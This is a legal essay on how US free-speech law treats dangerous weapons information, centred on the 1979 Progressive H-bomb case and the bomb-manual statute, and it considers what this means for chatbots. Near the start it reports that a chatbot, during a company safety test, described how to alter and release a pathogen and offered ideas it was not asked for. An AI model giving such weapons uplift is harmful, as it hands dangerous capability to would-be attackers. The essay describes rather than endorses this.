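# Dangerous Information, Free Speech and AI Help with Weapons: The Legal Precedents and the Positions of Civil-Liberties Groups

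## Dangerous information and the free-speech rules that apply to it

American law leaves people free to publish a great deal of information that could help someone do harm, such as chemistry textbooks, locksmiths' manuals and reports on software flaws. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", generally protects these publications. Weapons are a harder case than most subjects because the harm may be very large and nobody can take the information back. In 1979 the federal government went to court to keep a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. In the 1990s Congress and the courts took up bomb-making instructions and a handbook for contract killers. In 2011 federal officials asked two scientific journals to leave out details of experiments on transmissible bird flu.

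Each dispute was about whether a government may stop or punish the sharing of true information because someone could build a weapon with it. Chatbots raise the further question of whether the answer changes when an AI system supplies the information. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, investigators found that the man behind the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) relays a New York Times interview in which David Relman, a microbiologist and federal biosecurity adviser, said that during a test for an AI company, a chatbot described how to alter a dangerous pathogen and release it, and offered ideas he had not asked for. Neither account establishes how much the chatbot added to what a library or search engine would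 have supplied.

Weapons uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to make or use a weapon, compared with the other sources that person has. A chatbot gives no uplift by repeating a textbook the person already owns, but it may give a lot by finding the error in a novice's work. The weapons that cause most concern are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Federal criminal law on weapons instruction uses an older and wider term, "weapon of mass destruction". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the statutory definition includes ordinary bombs and grenades as well as chemical, biological and radiation weapons.

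### Whom the First Amendment binds, and what it leaves out

The First Amendment restrains governments, a principle lawyers call the state-action requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, starts from this requirement. Statutes, informal policies and single prosecutions all count as government action. A private company that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents usually raises no First Amendment issue, and neither does a journal that cuts a paragraph from a paper. That may change if officials informally pressured the company or journal to do so, a practice known as jawboning.

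A court will also ask whether the government is regulating speech at all. Books, films and video games are speech, and so are the acts of creating and distributing them. Possessing a pathogen or selling a chemical is conduct, and courts may give a law aimed at conduct little or no First Amendment review, even if it limits some speech. This is one reason controls on materials are legally easier to defend than controls on information about them.

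The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* (2024) lists the categories of speech that the Supreme Court generally recognises as falling outside the usual protection: incitement, true threats, fighting words, defamation, fraud, obscenity, child pornography and speech integral to criminal conduct. Dangerous information is not among them, and a new category is hard to establish because the Court ties these categories to history. A prosecutor who wants to punish weapons instructions can therefore either fit them into an existing category or defend the law under the tests that apply to protected speech. The plausible candidates among the existing categories are incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct, such as soliciting or aiding a crime.

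### Content, scrutiny and overbreadth

Those tests depend mainly on whether a law is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law applies to speech based on its subject or message. A ban on publishing instructions for making nerve gas is an example, since an official has to read the text to know whether the ban applies. A limit on the volume of concerts in a public park is content-neutral.

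| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Usually applies to | Content-based laws | Content-neutral laws and restrictions on commercial speech |
| Interest the government must show | Compelling | Important or substantial |
| Fit between the law and that interest | The least restrictive means available | Not substantially broader than necessary |

Governments rarely survive strict scrutiny. They do better under the intermediate test, though it too is demanding.

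A government that restricts weapons information can easily show a compelling interest. The Supreme Court has recognised national security as one, and a court would hardly doubt the importance of preventing a mass killing. It is harder to show that the restriction fits that interest. If the same text is available in university libraries and on foreign websites, a ban burdens every lawful reader and may stop very few criminals. The Congressional Research Service adds that the government must point to a harm that is real and "not merely conjectural", and that a preventive restriction must contribute materially to solving the problem. Evidence about uplift is therefore directly relevant, because a government that cannot show that a chatbot adds anything to the available sources will have trouble showing that a restriction on its answers prevents any harm.

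Courts can also strike down a law for overbreadth, which means that it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may lawfully forbid. Defendants can raise this objection even when the government could constitutionally have punished their own speech, because the doctrine is meant to protect other people whom the law would frighten into silence. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on selling depictions of animal cruelty, which covered hunting videos as well as films of animal fights. In 2023 it upheld a ban on encouraging or inducing immigration violations, but only after reading the words narrowly, so that they covered non-expressive conduct and speech integral to criminal conduct. A statute against "sharing information useful for making a biological weapon" would probably meet the same objection as the animal-cruelty law, since much of microbiology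 fits that description. Vague wording adds to the problem, because people who cannot tell what a law forbids tend to avoid lawful speech as well.

### The incitement test and why instructions fit it badly

When someone publishes a bomb recipe, lawyers tend to try incitement first. The test for incitement comes from the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film a rally, where he said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, and the trial court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

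The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to bring about "imminent lawless action" and the words are likely to have that effect. The prosecution must therefore prove intent, imminence and likelihood. The Court distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence is justified, which a state may not punish, from preparing a group for violent action.

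Under *Brandenburg*, someone who publishes a web page explaining how to build a bomb, without urging anyone to do it, cannot be punished for the page, even if a bomber could not have managed without it. The publisher may not care what readers do. If a reader sets off a bomb six months later, the crime was not imminent when the page was published. Almost all the other readers are curious or writing a novel and will never act on it, so no particular reading is likely to lead to a crime.

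The law professor Eugene Volokh explains why this mismatch exists in his 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech*. A criminal typically needs to want to commit the crime, know how to do it, and either believe he can get away with it or disregard the risk. Advocacy influences what people want, but it works slowly and others have time to argue back, so the law tolerates it until the crime is imminent. Instructions provide the knowledge at once, and no counterargument will make a reader forget them. They also appeal to people who plan ahead, so bomb-making advice is at least as dangerous months before an attack as it is the day before.

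Volokh uses the term "crime-facilitating speech" for speech that gives listeners information they can use to commit a crime, whether or not the speaker wants that. The category's breadth is a problem because it includes not only the murder manual but also the academic paper on a computer security bug and the newspaper story that names a website full of pirated music. Most such speech also has lawful uses, and a publisher usually cannot tell which readers plan to use it for a crime.

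When Volokh wrote, the Supreme Court had never squarely ruled on speech of this kind, and lower courts disagreed. Two federal appeals decisions applied *Brandenburg* to advice on evading taxes and on running a gang, and held that the advice was protected. Several others denied protection to speech that intentionally helped people evade taxes, make drugs or kill for hire. *A Test for Criminally Instructional Speech*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, criticises the courts' reliance on incitement and argues that aiding-and-abetting law is a better model.

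Volokh would protect most crime-facilitating speech, with three exceptions. A state could punish speech to a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely criminals, and speech with almost no lawful use, such as a list of stolen passwords. It could also restrict information that might cause harm on the order of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if the information has real scientific value. Volokh concedes that this last exception requires more trust in the government than free-speech law normally does, and that badly designed secrecy could hinder the people who develop defences more than it hinders attackers. He replies, partly on tactical grounds, that judges will probably uphold such restrictions anyway, so it is better to justify them openly by the risk of tens of thousands of deaths than by a theory that would also cover lesser dangers. This is a scholar's proposal and not settled law,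 but the exception for weapons of this scale is significant because Volokh would protect so much other dangerous speech.

### Four ways of limiting information

A government that wants to limit dangerous information can seek a court order, impose a penalty, make a request, attach conditions to the funding it provides, or require a licence. The constitutional objections to these methods differ considerably.

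A prior restraint is a government order, such as a court injunction, or a licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Courts apply a strong presumption against prior restraints. This hostility goes back to the English licensing system, which until 1695 barred anyone from printing without the approval of state or church. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* traces the American cases from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a law that let judges permanently forbid a newspaper to publish scandalous material. The Court left room for exceptional cases, such as publication of the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, but at least five of the nine justices accepted that some prior restraints could be constitutional. Justice Potter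 Stewart would have required "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The government won an order against the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979, but the same information appeared elsewhere before any appeals court could rule.

Criminal and civil penalties are subsequent punishments, meaning that they are imposed after the speech. The public still hears what the speaker has to say, and the speaker gets a trial. Civil liability is not necessarily milder than a criminal penalty, since a damages award can take a person's house and life savings. In a 1997 report to Congress, the Justice Department took the view that the government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if using it would be dangerous. The federal statute on bomb-making instruction that followed in 1999 therefore has a mental-state requirement. The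 Congressional Research Service explains that the statute applies only if the instructor intends the lesson to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

With the bird-flu papers, the government made a request, which a speaker is legally free to refuse. Funding conditions have more force, because a laboratory that depends on federal grants can seldom reject the conditions attached to them. The government may choose what it pays for and set the terms of its own programmes, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside those programmes.

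Licensing rules require people to get permission in advance. When that permission depends on what someone wants to say, licensing is the oldest form of prior restraint, and courts may insist on safeguards, such as requiring the government to go to court promptly and justify a refusal. But governments also license businesses and professions to protect health and safety, and not all of those schemes raise the same concern about censorship. Export controls are the difficult case. They can require a licence before someone sends software or technical data abroad, and officials have applied them to encryption code and to model weights, the numbers set by training that determine how an AI model turns an input into an output.

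### The groups in the debate, and the AI question

Five civil-liberties organisations and two think tanks are prominent in arguments over speech and technology. TechFreedom and Cato are also sceptical of much economic regulation, so their objections to an AI law may rest partly on grounds other than free speech.

- The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a civil-liberties organisation that litigates and lobbies on constitutional rights of all kinds. Its lawyers represented Brandenburg.
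- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a civil-liberties organisation that concentrates on digital technology.
- The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is a civil-liberties organisation for free speech. Its legislative counsel, John Coleman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, describes it as non-partisan.
- The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) is a civil-liberties organisation that works mostly on technology policy.
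- The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is a civil-liberties organisation that brings lawsuits and publishes research on speech and the press.
- TechFreedom is a technology-policy think tank.
- The Cato Institute is a libertarian think tank.

Some civil-liberties groups have said how they think the First Amendment applies to AI in general. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* treats AI as a communication tool that the First Amendment covers much as it covers the printing press or the internet. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Corbin Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on the AI company's right to make editorial choices about its model.

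Courts have said little about whether a language model's output is speech. The first court to face the question said in 2025 that it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and the parties then settled, according to Daniel Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026). Even a firm ruling that output is speech would not settle whether the First Amendment protects AI help with weapons, because speech can still belong to an unprotected category, as the law professor Mary Anne Franks points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

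The unprotected category most likely to cover weapons instructions is speech integral to criminal conduct, but it is hard to apply to chatbots. The existing rules depend heavily on what the speaker intended or knew, and courts developed them in cases about human speakers. The publisher of a manual addresses the general public and knows nothing about the individual reader. A chatbot answers one person, who may have just typed out what he means to do, but usually nobody at the company has read the exchange.

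## Blocking publication in advance: the 1979 hydrogen-bomb article

In March 1979 a federal judge in Milwaukee barred *The Progressive*, a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The ban lasted more than six months and is the clearest American example of a court blocking weapons information before publication. The magazine had a circulation of about 40,000 and no connection with the weapons programme.

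In 1978 The Progressive's editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer, to research an article about nuclear secrecy. Erwin Knoll, the editor, explained why in a June 1979 talk archived by the public broadcaster MPR (1979). He said a congressman had asked why the government was making more plutonium, and officials had replied that his questions were classified. He also said the Navy was building bunkers for nuclear warheads a mile and a half from the main runway at Honolulu's airport, and had refused on security grounds to discuss what would happen if an aircraft hit them. Knoll and his colleagues suspected that officials were using secrecy to avoid public argument. Morland's job was to find out how much an outsider could learn.

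### From library research to a court order

Morland had been an Air Force officer and a commercial pilot, and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), written by four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who helped the defence, describes how he spent six months reading widely, interviewing Department of Energy officials and visiting weapons plants and museums. Knoll said that Morland always identified himself as a reporter and never saw a classified document. The draft that the four physicists reviewed contained no dimensions or other quantities, and they thought that a country starting from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars.

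The government learned of the article from George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A graduate student who was reviewing a draft for the magazine had passed his copy to Rathjens. Rathjens urged the editors not to print the article and, when they refused, gave the draft to the Department of Energy. On 27 February 1979 the editors themselves sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

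According to Judge Robert Warren's findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the department's general counsel phoned the editors on 1 March and told them that the article contained Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. The next day another official offered to help rewrite the passages at issue so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order, and the government sued the next day. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order, a short ban that applies until a court can hear evidence. On 26 March he replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which would have lasted until a full trial.

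### Restricted Data

Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them under rules that presidents set by executive order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 instead makes a category of nuclear information, called Restricted Data, secret from the moment it exists, or "born secret", until the government declassifies it. Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy.

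Government lawyers read the definition to cover information that private citizens work out for themselves. Knoll told his audience that, on this reading, two people who sketched an idea on paper could not lawfully show it to anyone. DeVolpi and colleagues thought it "far from clear" that the Constitution allows the government to classify private work in this way. The Pentagon Papers, by contrast, were the government's own documents.

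Another provision makes it a crime to communicate or disclose Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The government can also ask a court for an injunction against a violation. The "reason to believe" standard is a low mental-state requirement, because a publisher who hopes to prevent nuclear war can still have reason to believe that a foreign government will learn something from the article. The 1999 statute on bomb-making instruction sets a much higher standard by requiring intent or knowledge.

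### What the Supreme Court had allowed

Whatever the Act said, the injunction also had to fit the narrow exception that *Near v. Minnesota* had left open in 1931. The Supreme Court's examples, such as the sailing dates of troopships, came from wartime. In such cases, the harm follows quickly and directly. An enemy who learns when a ship sails can send a submarine to meet it without first having to invent or build anything.

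The Pentagon Papers decision of 1971 required stronger proof, although the justices gave separate reasons. Stewart, whose opinion Justice Byron White joined, required that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that it would inevitably and immediately cause harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also pointed out that Congress had not authorised an injunction of this kind.

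Warren concluded that the government had passed Stewart's test, but he left out Stewart's word "surely". He described the test as one of "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", and in his conclusions of law he relied on the "likelihood" of such an injury. He also changed what counted as the harm by treating the faster spread of hydrogen-bomb capability as the direct and immediate damage, so the government did not have to show that any country would use the weapon. DeVolpi and colleagues argued that the government had never shown that the article would surely do the damage Stewart described.

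### Warren's reasoning and the replies to it

For Warren, the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case was that Congress had passed a statute, which answered the objection White and Marshall had raised in 1971. But the statute could not settle the constitutional question, because Congress cannot authorise what the First Amendment forbids, and the injunction that the Supreme Court struck down in *Near* also rested on a statute. The magazine's lawyers added that the government had never before used the Atomic Energy Act to stop or punish political speech. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, Knoll's account for the November 1979 issue, quotes their count of more than 25 publications and broadcasts that had stated at least one of the disputed concepts without the government taking action. Warren also wrote that the likely harm would have justified an injunction even without the statute.

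Warren also relied on the information being technical. The Pentagon Papers were a history of events three to twenty years old, and he thought their release had threatened little beyond embarrassment, whereas Morland was describing how a weapon in the current arsenal worked. That is a fair point about danger, but it does not show that technical writing deserves less protection than history. Government lawyers made this broader claim only on appeal, when they argued that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. The *Chicago Tribune* replied in an editorial that, in a technological age, the dangers people face often depend on highly technical disputes. Citizens can hardly argue about reactor safety or missile accuracy without technical facts.

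The magazine struggled to show that the public needed the details. Warren could find "no plausible reason" why a debate about nuclear policy required them. Knoll had compared the article to a plain account of how a car engine works, which helps a citizen who worries about air pollution but does not enable him to build a car. He said that Morland explained what weapons designers hoped to achieve by testing, which voters needed to know to judge a proposed test-ban treaty. The four Argonne physicists, though friendly to the magazine, thought at the time that Morland could have made his case against secrecy with far less detail.

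There are two better answers to Warren on this point. First, the details were the magazine's evidence, since few readers will believe that a secret is a sham unless they see how easily a reporter found it. Second, a judge who asks what readers need is making an editor's decision. The government has to justify the restriction, and speakers do not normally have to prove that the public needs what they say.

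Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends and get the weapon sooner. Only five countries had one 26 years after the first American test, and he thought that delaying others could by itself matter a great deal.

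Physicists disagreed about how much time the article would save a foreign weapons program. *Is the H-Bomb Secret Out?* (1979), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reprints a brief with their competing estimates. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate and the government's most eminent witness, said publication would "substantially hasten" the spread of the weapon. Hugh DeWitt of the Livermore weapons laboratory said it would save a foreign design group only a few days. Some of the officials who predicted harm had not assessed the article themselves. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, which the magazine ran in May 1979, excerpts a government affidavit whose author wrote that he lacked the technical competence to assess the disclosures and was relying on other people's affidavits.

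### How much was still secret

The defence mainly argued that the article revealed nothing new. Theodore Postol, one of the Argonne physicists, swore that a physicist who studied the hydrogen-bomb article in the *Encyclopedia Americana* would quickly reach Morland's conclusions. Edward Teller, who helped invent the weapon, had written the encyclopedia article. A reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* then spent a week in public libraries and published an article on thermonuclear weapons, which the magazine submitted as evidence. The court order barred Knoll from saying whether the *Sentinel* article was accurate.

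Warren answered that scattered facts differ from an assembled account. He found that some concepts in the article were not public. For the rest, he wrote, it took skill to recognise the relevant facts and put them together. He gave the example of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which few people could have done.

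This reasoning became much harder to defend within three months. A researcher working for the ACLU found that a government weapons report had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, for years. In his MPR talk, Knoll read out a stipulation, a formal statement of agreed facts, that the Justice Department had just signed. In it the government accepted that the report revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret, and that a competent scientist who had read the report would learn nothing significant from Morland's article. Officials had declassified the report by the mid-1970s, removed it from the open shelves in May 1978 and marked it secret again in May 1979. DeVolpi and colleagues describe a second weapons report that the government had declassified by mistake. Warren's finding that some of the concepts were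 not public is hard to reconcile with the stipulation, although it is not clear that anyone in his courtroom in March knew about the report. Courts risk missing such evidence whenever they decide on a prior restraint in a few weeks.

Even so, the government maintained that earlier disclosure did not settle the matter and that a court should ask what practical difference a new one would make. Two of the physicists argued about this in private letters, which Morland (2002) later published in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence*. Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapons designer and defence witness, argued that any country able to use the article could already build an atomic bomb. It would therefore have good physicists, and if it wanted a hydrogen bomb it would have them search the published literature systematically. Kidder put the chance that they would miss the relevant papers, or fail to understand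 them together, at nil. Bethe was thinking of countries with some industry and competent scientists who might not be "quite good enough" to find the main idea on their own. He pointed out that France had excellent physicists and badly wanted the weapon, yet took about ten years after its first atomic bomb to build a hydrogen bomb.

Kidder and Bethe's underlying disagreement was about how many countries could build the weapon with the article but not without it. Kidder thought there were practically none. Bethe thought there were a few, and that an easy way to build a hydrogen bomb might also tempt a country that had not planned to build any nuclear weapons. He called the earlier disclosures a "slow leak" and the article a "blow-out". In a last, undated note, Bethe told Kidder he had been right about two of the published sources, one of them the encyclopedia article, but still disagreed with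 him about France. Kidder took the note as a concession that the secret had already been public. That is a generous reading of a few words, and the court never saw the note.

The lawsuit itself also revealed information. An outsider who read Morland's article could not know whether his description was right until government witnesses stated in public affidavits that it was essentially correct. DeVolpi and his colleagues wrote to a Senate subcommittee to complain about this breach of security, and the Department of Energy responded by classifying their letter.

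### Severity times probability

Warren reasoned that a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, but that a later court could correct it. A wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This "disparity of risk", as he called it, led him to favour the government even though he was unsure how likely the disaster was.

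The reasoning amounts to multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders after weighing the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability". *Brandenburg* later set a different test for advocacy.

An invented example illustrates the method. Suppose that a thermonuclear war would kill 100 million people, and that the article could cause one only if a government able to build an atomic bomb read it, learned something it could not have found elsewhere, built a hydrogen bomb as a result, and then used the bomb. The table shows the expected deaths, or the number of people at risk multiplied by the chance that all four steps happen. The last column uses the same guessed chances for a bomb that could kill 100 people.

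| Guessed chance of each step | Chance of all four | Expected deaths if 100 million are at risk | Expected deaths if 100 are at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.000001 |

In the first row, the harm is so large that a one-in-10,000 chance of it is enough to justify suppressing almost any magazine article, though the same chance would not justify suppressing anything in the case of the smaller bomb. In the second row, the expected loss from a nuclear war falls from 10,000 deaths to one only because somebody guessed one in 100 for each step instead of one in ten. No witness could have told Warren which guess was better. The experts could argue about how many days or years the article might save, but nobody could measure the chance that a country would go on to build the weapon and use it.

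The calculation also leaves out the risks of secrecy. Kidder argued that the illusion of a secret gave people false security, and that without it they would pay more attention to controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, the materials that really limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If suppressing the article had even a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a war in this way, there would be another 10,000 expected deaths to count against suppression.

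Stewart's test does not permit this trade. A one-in-10,000 chance of harm does not meet the requirement that harm "surely" result, however many people are at risk, and a harm that depends on four decisions by a foreign government is hardly direct. But a judge who followed the test strictly would also have to allow a publication with a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, which is a serious weakness. Volokh's proposed exception for catastrophic harms is meant for this kind of case. The problem with Warren's version is that he set no minimum probability, so a government that describes a bad enough disaster would have to prove very little else.

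### Who backed the magazine, and who hesitated

The ACLU and its Wisconsin affiliate filed friend-of-the-court briefs in March. According to DeVolpi and colleagues, the ACLU suggested that Warren appoint an independent panel of experts to advise him on how sensitive the article was. He refused because he thought a panel would only add to the conflicting opinions. The suggestion was about how to establish the facts, so we can't tell from it what the ACLU would have said if the panel had found a real danger. The ACLU's national legal staff also represented the magazine's editors.

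Many scientists who campaigned against the arms race wanted the magazine to give way. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had about 7,000 members, and its founders included builders of the first atomic bombs. Rathjens had just stepped down as its chairman. In its brief to Warren, the group said it was inclined to believe in both keeping weapons secrets and a strong First Amendment. It saw no useful purpose in the technical details and feared that the Supreme Court would end up setting a precedent for prior restraint. It wrote that the magazine owed it to the rest of the press not to provoke "unnecessary and possibly unwinnable fights". A committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science sent the editors a telegram urging them to change the article voluntarily, after discussion with the government if necessary.

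FAS proposed mediation, and Warren adopted the idea on the day of the injunction. He offered to appoint two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer or retired judge, who would try to resolve the dispute over deletions within ten days. The government agreed. The magazine's lawyer replied that the editors did not regard their First Amendment rights as negotiable, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Warren said he had hoped to avoid what might become "a dangerous precedent", and issued the injunction.

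The press was divided at first. On 11 March *The New York Times* called a week or two of restraint a "tolerable price" for a monthly magazine. Two weeks later, before the injunction, it decided that the government had failed to prove its case. *The Washington Post* thought that the government had at last found a First Amendment case it could win. Its editorial, titled "John Mitchell's Dream Case" after President Nixon's attorney general, urged the magazine to delete the disputed passages voluntarily. In May a committee of the American Society of Newspaper Editors hesitated to support the magazine. After a day's consideration, the society's board voted unanimously to join the appeal because the government had not met Stewart's standard, but it took no position on the merits of the article. The National Association of Broadcasters, the Association of American Publishers and several dozen magazines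 also joined friend-of-the-court briefs.

Knoll resented the advice to retreat. He wrote that if the First Amendment could survive only when people gave up its protection, it was already gone. But the cautious groups understood the danger of continuing. They expected the higher courts to agree with Warren, and a Supreme Court ruling for the government would have bound every court in the country. Nobody can know whether the higher courts would have agreed with him, because the government dropped the case before they ruled.

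### The appeal and the government's withdrawal

On 15 June Warren refused to lift the injunction, in an opinion that he kept secret even from the editors. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court turned down requests for a faster hearing, so three appeals judges did not hear the case in Chicago until 13 September. By then Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, was running a contest as a hobby for hydrogen-bomb designs based on public sources. The first entry that the government classified would win. Hansen had also described his own design in a letter to Senator Charles Percy, partly to show how much an amateur could work out without seeing Morland's article.

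The Department of Energy classified Hansen's letter. On 15 September the government obtained an order that stopped the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, from printing it. The next day the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, published it in full, and on 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop both cases. The government said the letter had made the secret public. Its case had been weakening since the discovery at Los Alamos, and Knoll suspected that officials had been waiting for a face-saving way to drop it.

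The government still tried to keep parts of the court file secret. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, quotes government lawyers telling the court that some of their sealed filings were more sensitive than the article. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 28 September, and *The Progressive* printed the article in its November issue. The Justice Department looked into criminal charges over the disclosures and announced in September 1980 that it would bring none.

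### A ruling that no appeals court reviewed

The editors opposed the dismissal because they wanted a decision. Their lawyers argued that the government could do the same thing to another publisher and again withdraw before an appeals court ruled. The judges dismissed the case anyway. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) gives the case name, the docket numbers and the word "dismissed", but no opinion.

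The case left only one district judge's ruling, which binds no other court, although lawyers can cite it and a judge may find it persuasive. The ruling was also preliminary, so Warren had to decide only whether the government was likely to win, and he worked from written affidavits without a trial or cross-examination. No higher court decided whether the article met Stewart's test, whether the Atomic Energy Act may cover information that private people work out for themselves, or whether technical information has less protection than other speech.

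Commentators disagree about whether the case set a precedent. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion "continues to provide precedent" for later decisions about classified information. DeVolpi and colleagues thought the precedent had yet to be established, and noted that the government had preserved its "born secret" reading of the Act by withdrawing. DeVolpi and colleagues are right about the law, since an opinion that binds nobody is a weak precedent. In practice, however, the government had blocked a magazine article for half a year without losing on any point of law. The columnist Anthony Lewis warned at the time that other administrations could take advantage of this.

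The ruling is even weaker outside the nuclear field. The FAS brief suggested that recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish, and Warren repeated the example in his opinion. But Congress has passed no "born secret" law for biology or chemistry. Without the kind of statute that Warren considered so important, a government that wanted to block an article on a pathogen would have to rely on his short statement that the harm alone would have been enough.

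## Punishing instruction: bomb-making manuals and the speaker's knowledge

Since 1999, a federal statute has made it a crime, in some circumstances, to teach someone how to make a biological or chemical weapon. The statute punishes the speaker afterward rather than blocking the speech in advance. It grew out of a dispute over recipes for ordinary bombs.

The best-known American collection of such recipes is *The Anarchist Cookbook*. William Powell wrote it as a young opponent of the Vietnam War, and a commercial publisher released it in 1971. Powell later regretted the book and wanted it withdrawn, but he did not own the copyright. Congress treated such manuals as an urgent matter only after 19 April 1995, when Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. According to the Congressional Research Service, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the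 internet within hours of the attack.

### The Feinstein proposal

Less than a month later Robert Litt, a Justice Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that explosives guides were easy to find online, in bookshops and in public libraries. He also warned that the First Amendment limited what Congress could do, as the Department of Justice (1997) later reported to Congress. On 5 June 1995 Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to punish anyone who taught or distributed information on making explosives while intending or knowing that someone would use it for a crime.

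The Senate approved the proposal by a unanimous voice vote, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it from the final anti-terrorism bill and asked the Attorney General for a study instead. Senator Joe Biden tried to send the bill back to them to restore it, but lost 51 to 48. The Senate added the proposal to defence bills in 1996 and 1997, and negotiators removed it both times.

The Congressional Research Service attributes part of the delay to First Amendment concerns. During the Senate debate, Orrin Hatch spoke up for explosives manufacturers, who teach their customers how to make and use explosives lawfully, and legal commentators doubted that the proposal was constitutional. The service's history of the bill includes no statement by a civil-liberties group, but such groups did take a side in a lawsuit over a murder manual that was in the courts in the same years.

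### The 1997 report

The study that Congress had ordered, published in April 1997, found that bomb-making information was widely available. The Library of Congress held at least 50 publications largely devoted to it, the FBI's explosives unit had collected about 48 more from commercial sources, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Some of the publications, such as a manual for road builders and a 1918 guide to clearing farmland of rocks, had plainly lawful purposes. A bombing suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted working from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for another bomber. Any law that kept that article from him would also have restricted ordinary crime reporting.

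The evidence that such texts had contributed to crimes was weaker. Investigators had found a copy of the *Cookbook* in the home of Walter Leroy Moody, who murdered a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs. People connected with the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center had manuals copied from American books. Four members of a Minnesota tax-protest group had learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make the poison ricin before the FBI arrested them. Federal agents also counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which suspects had downloaded bomb-making literature.

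Most of this was evidence of possession, and the department described it as circumstantial. Bombing incidents had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department had no data on how much of the increase, if any, came from published instructions. It still expected such instructions to play "a significant role" in future attacks. That prediction may have been right, but nobody had tested how the bombers would have managed without the manuals, which is the comparison needed to measure weapons uplift.

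The department distinguished between publishing information to the world and helping a particular person commit a crime. In its view, the general rule against punishing truthful publication applied even when the publisher could foresee that some reader would misuse the text. It relied on *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), in which the Supreme Court refused to let a rape victim collect damages from a newspaper that had printed her name after a reporter lawfully obtained it from the police. Restricting information that is already public rarely serves a meaningful interest. The department could not imagine courts allowing a ban on bomb manuals while the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and government handbooks contained equivalent information.

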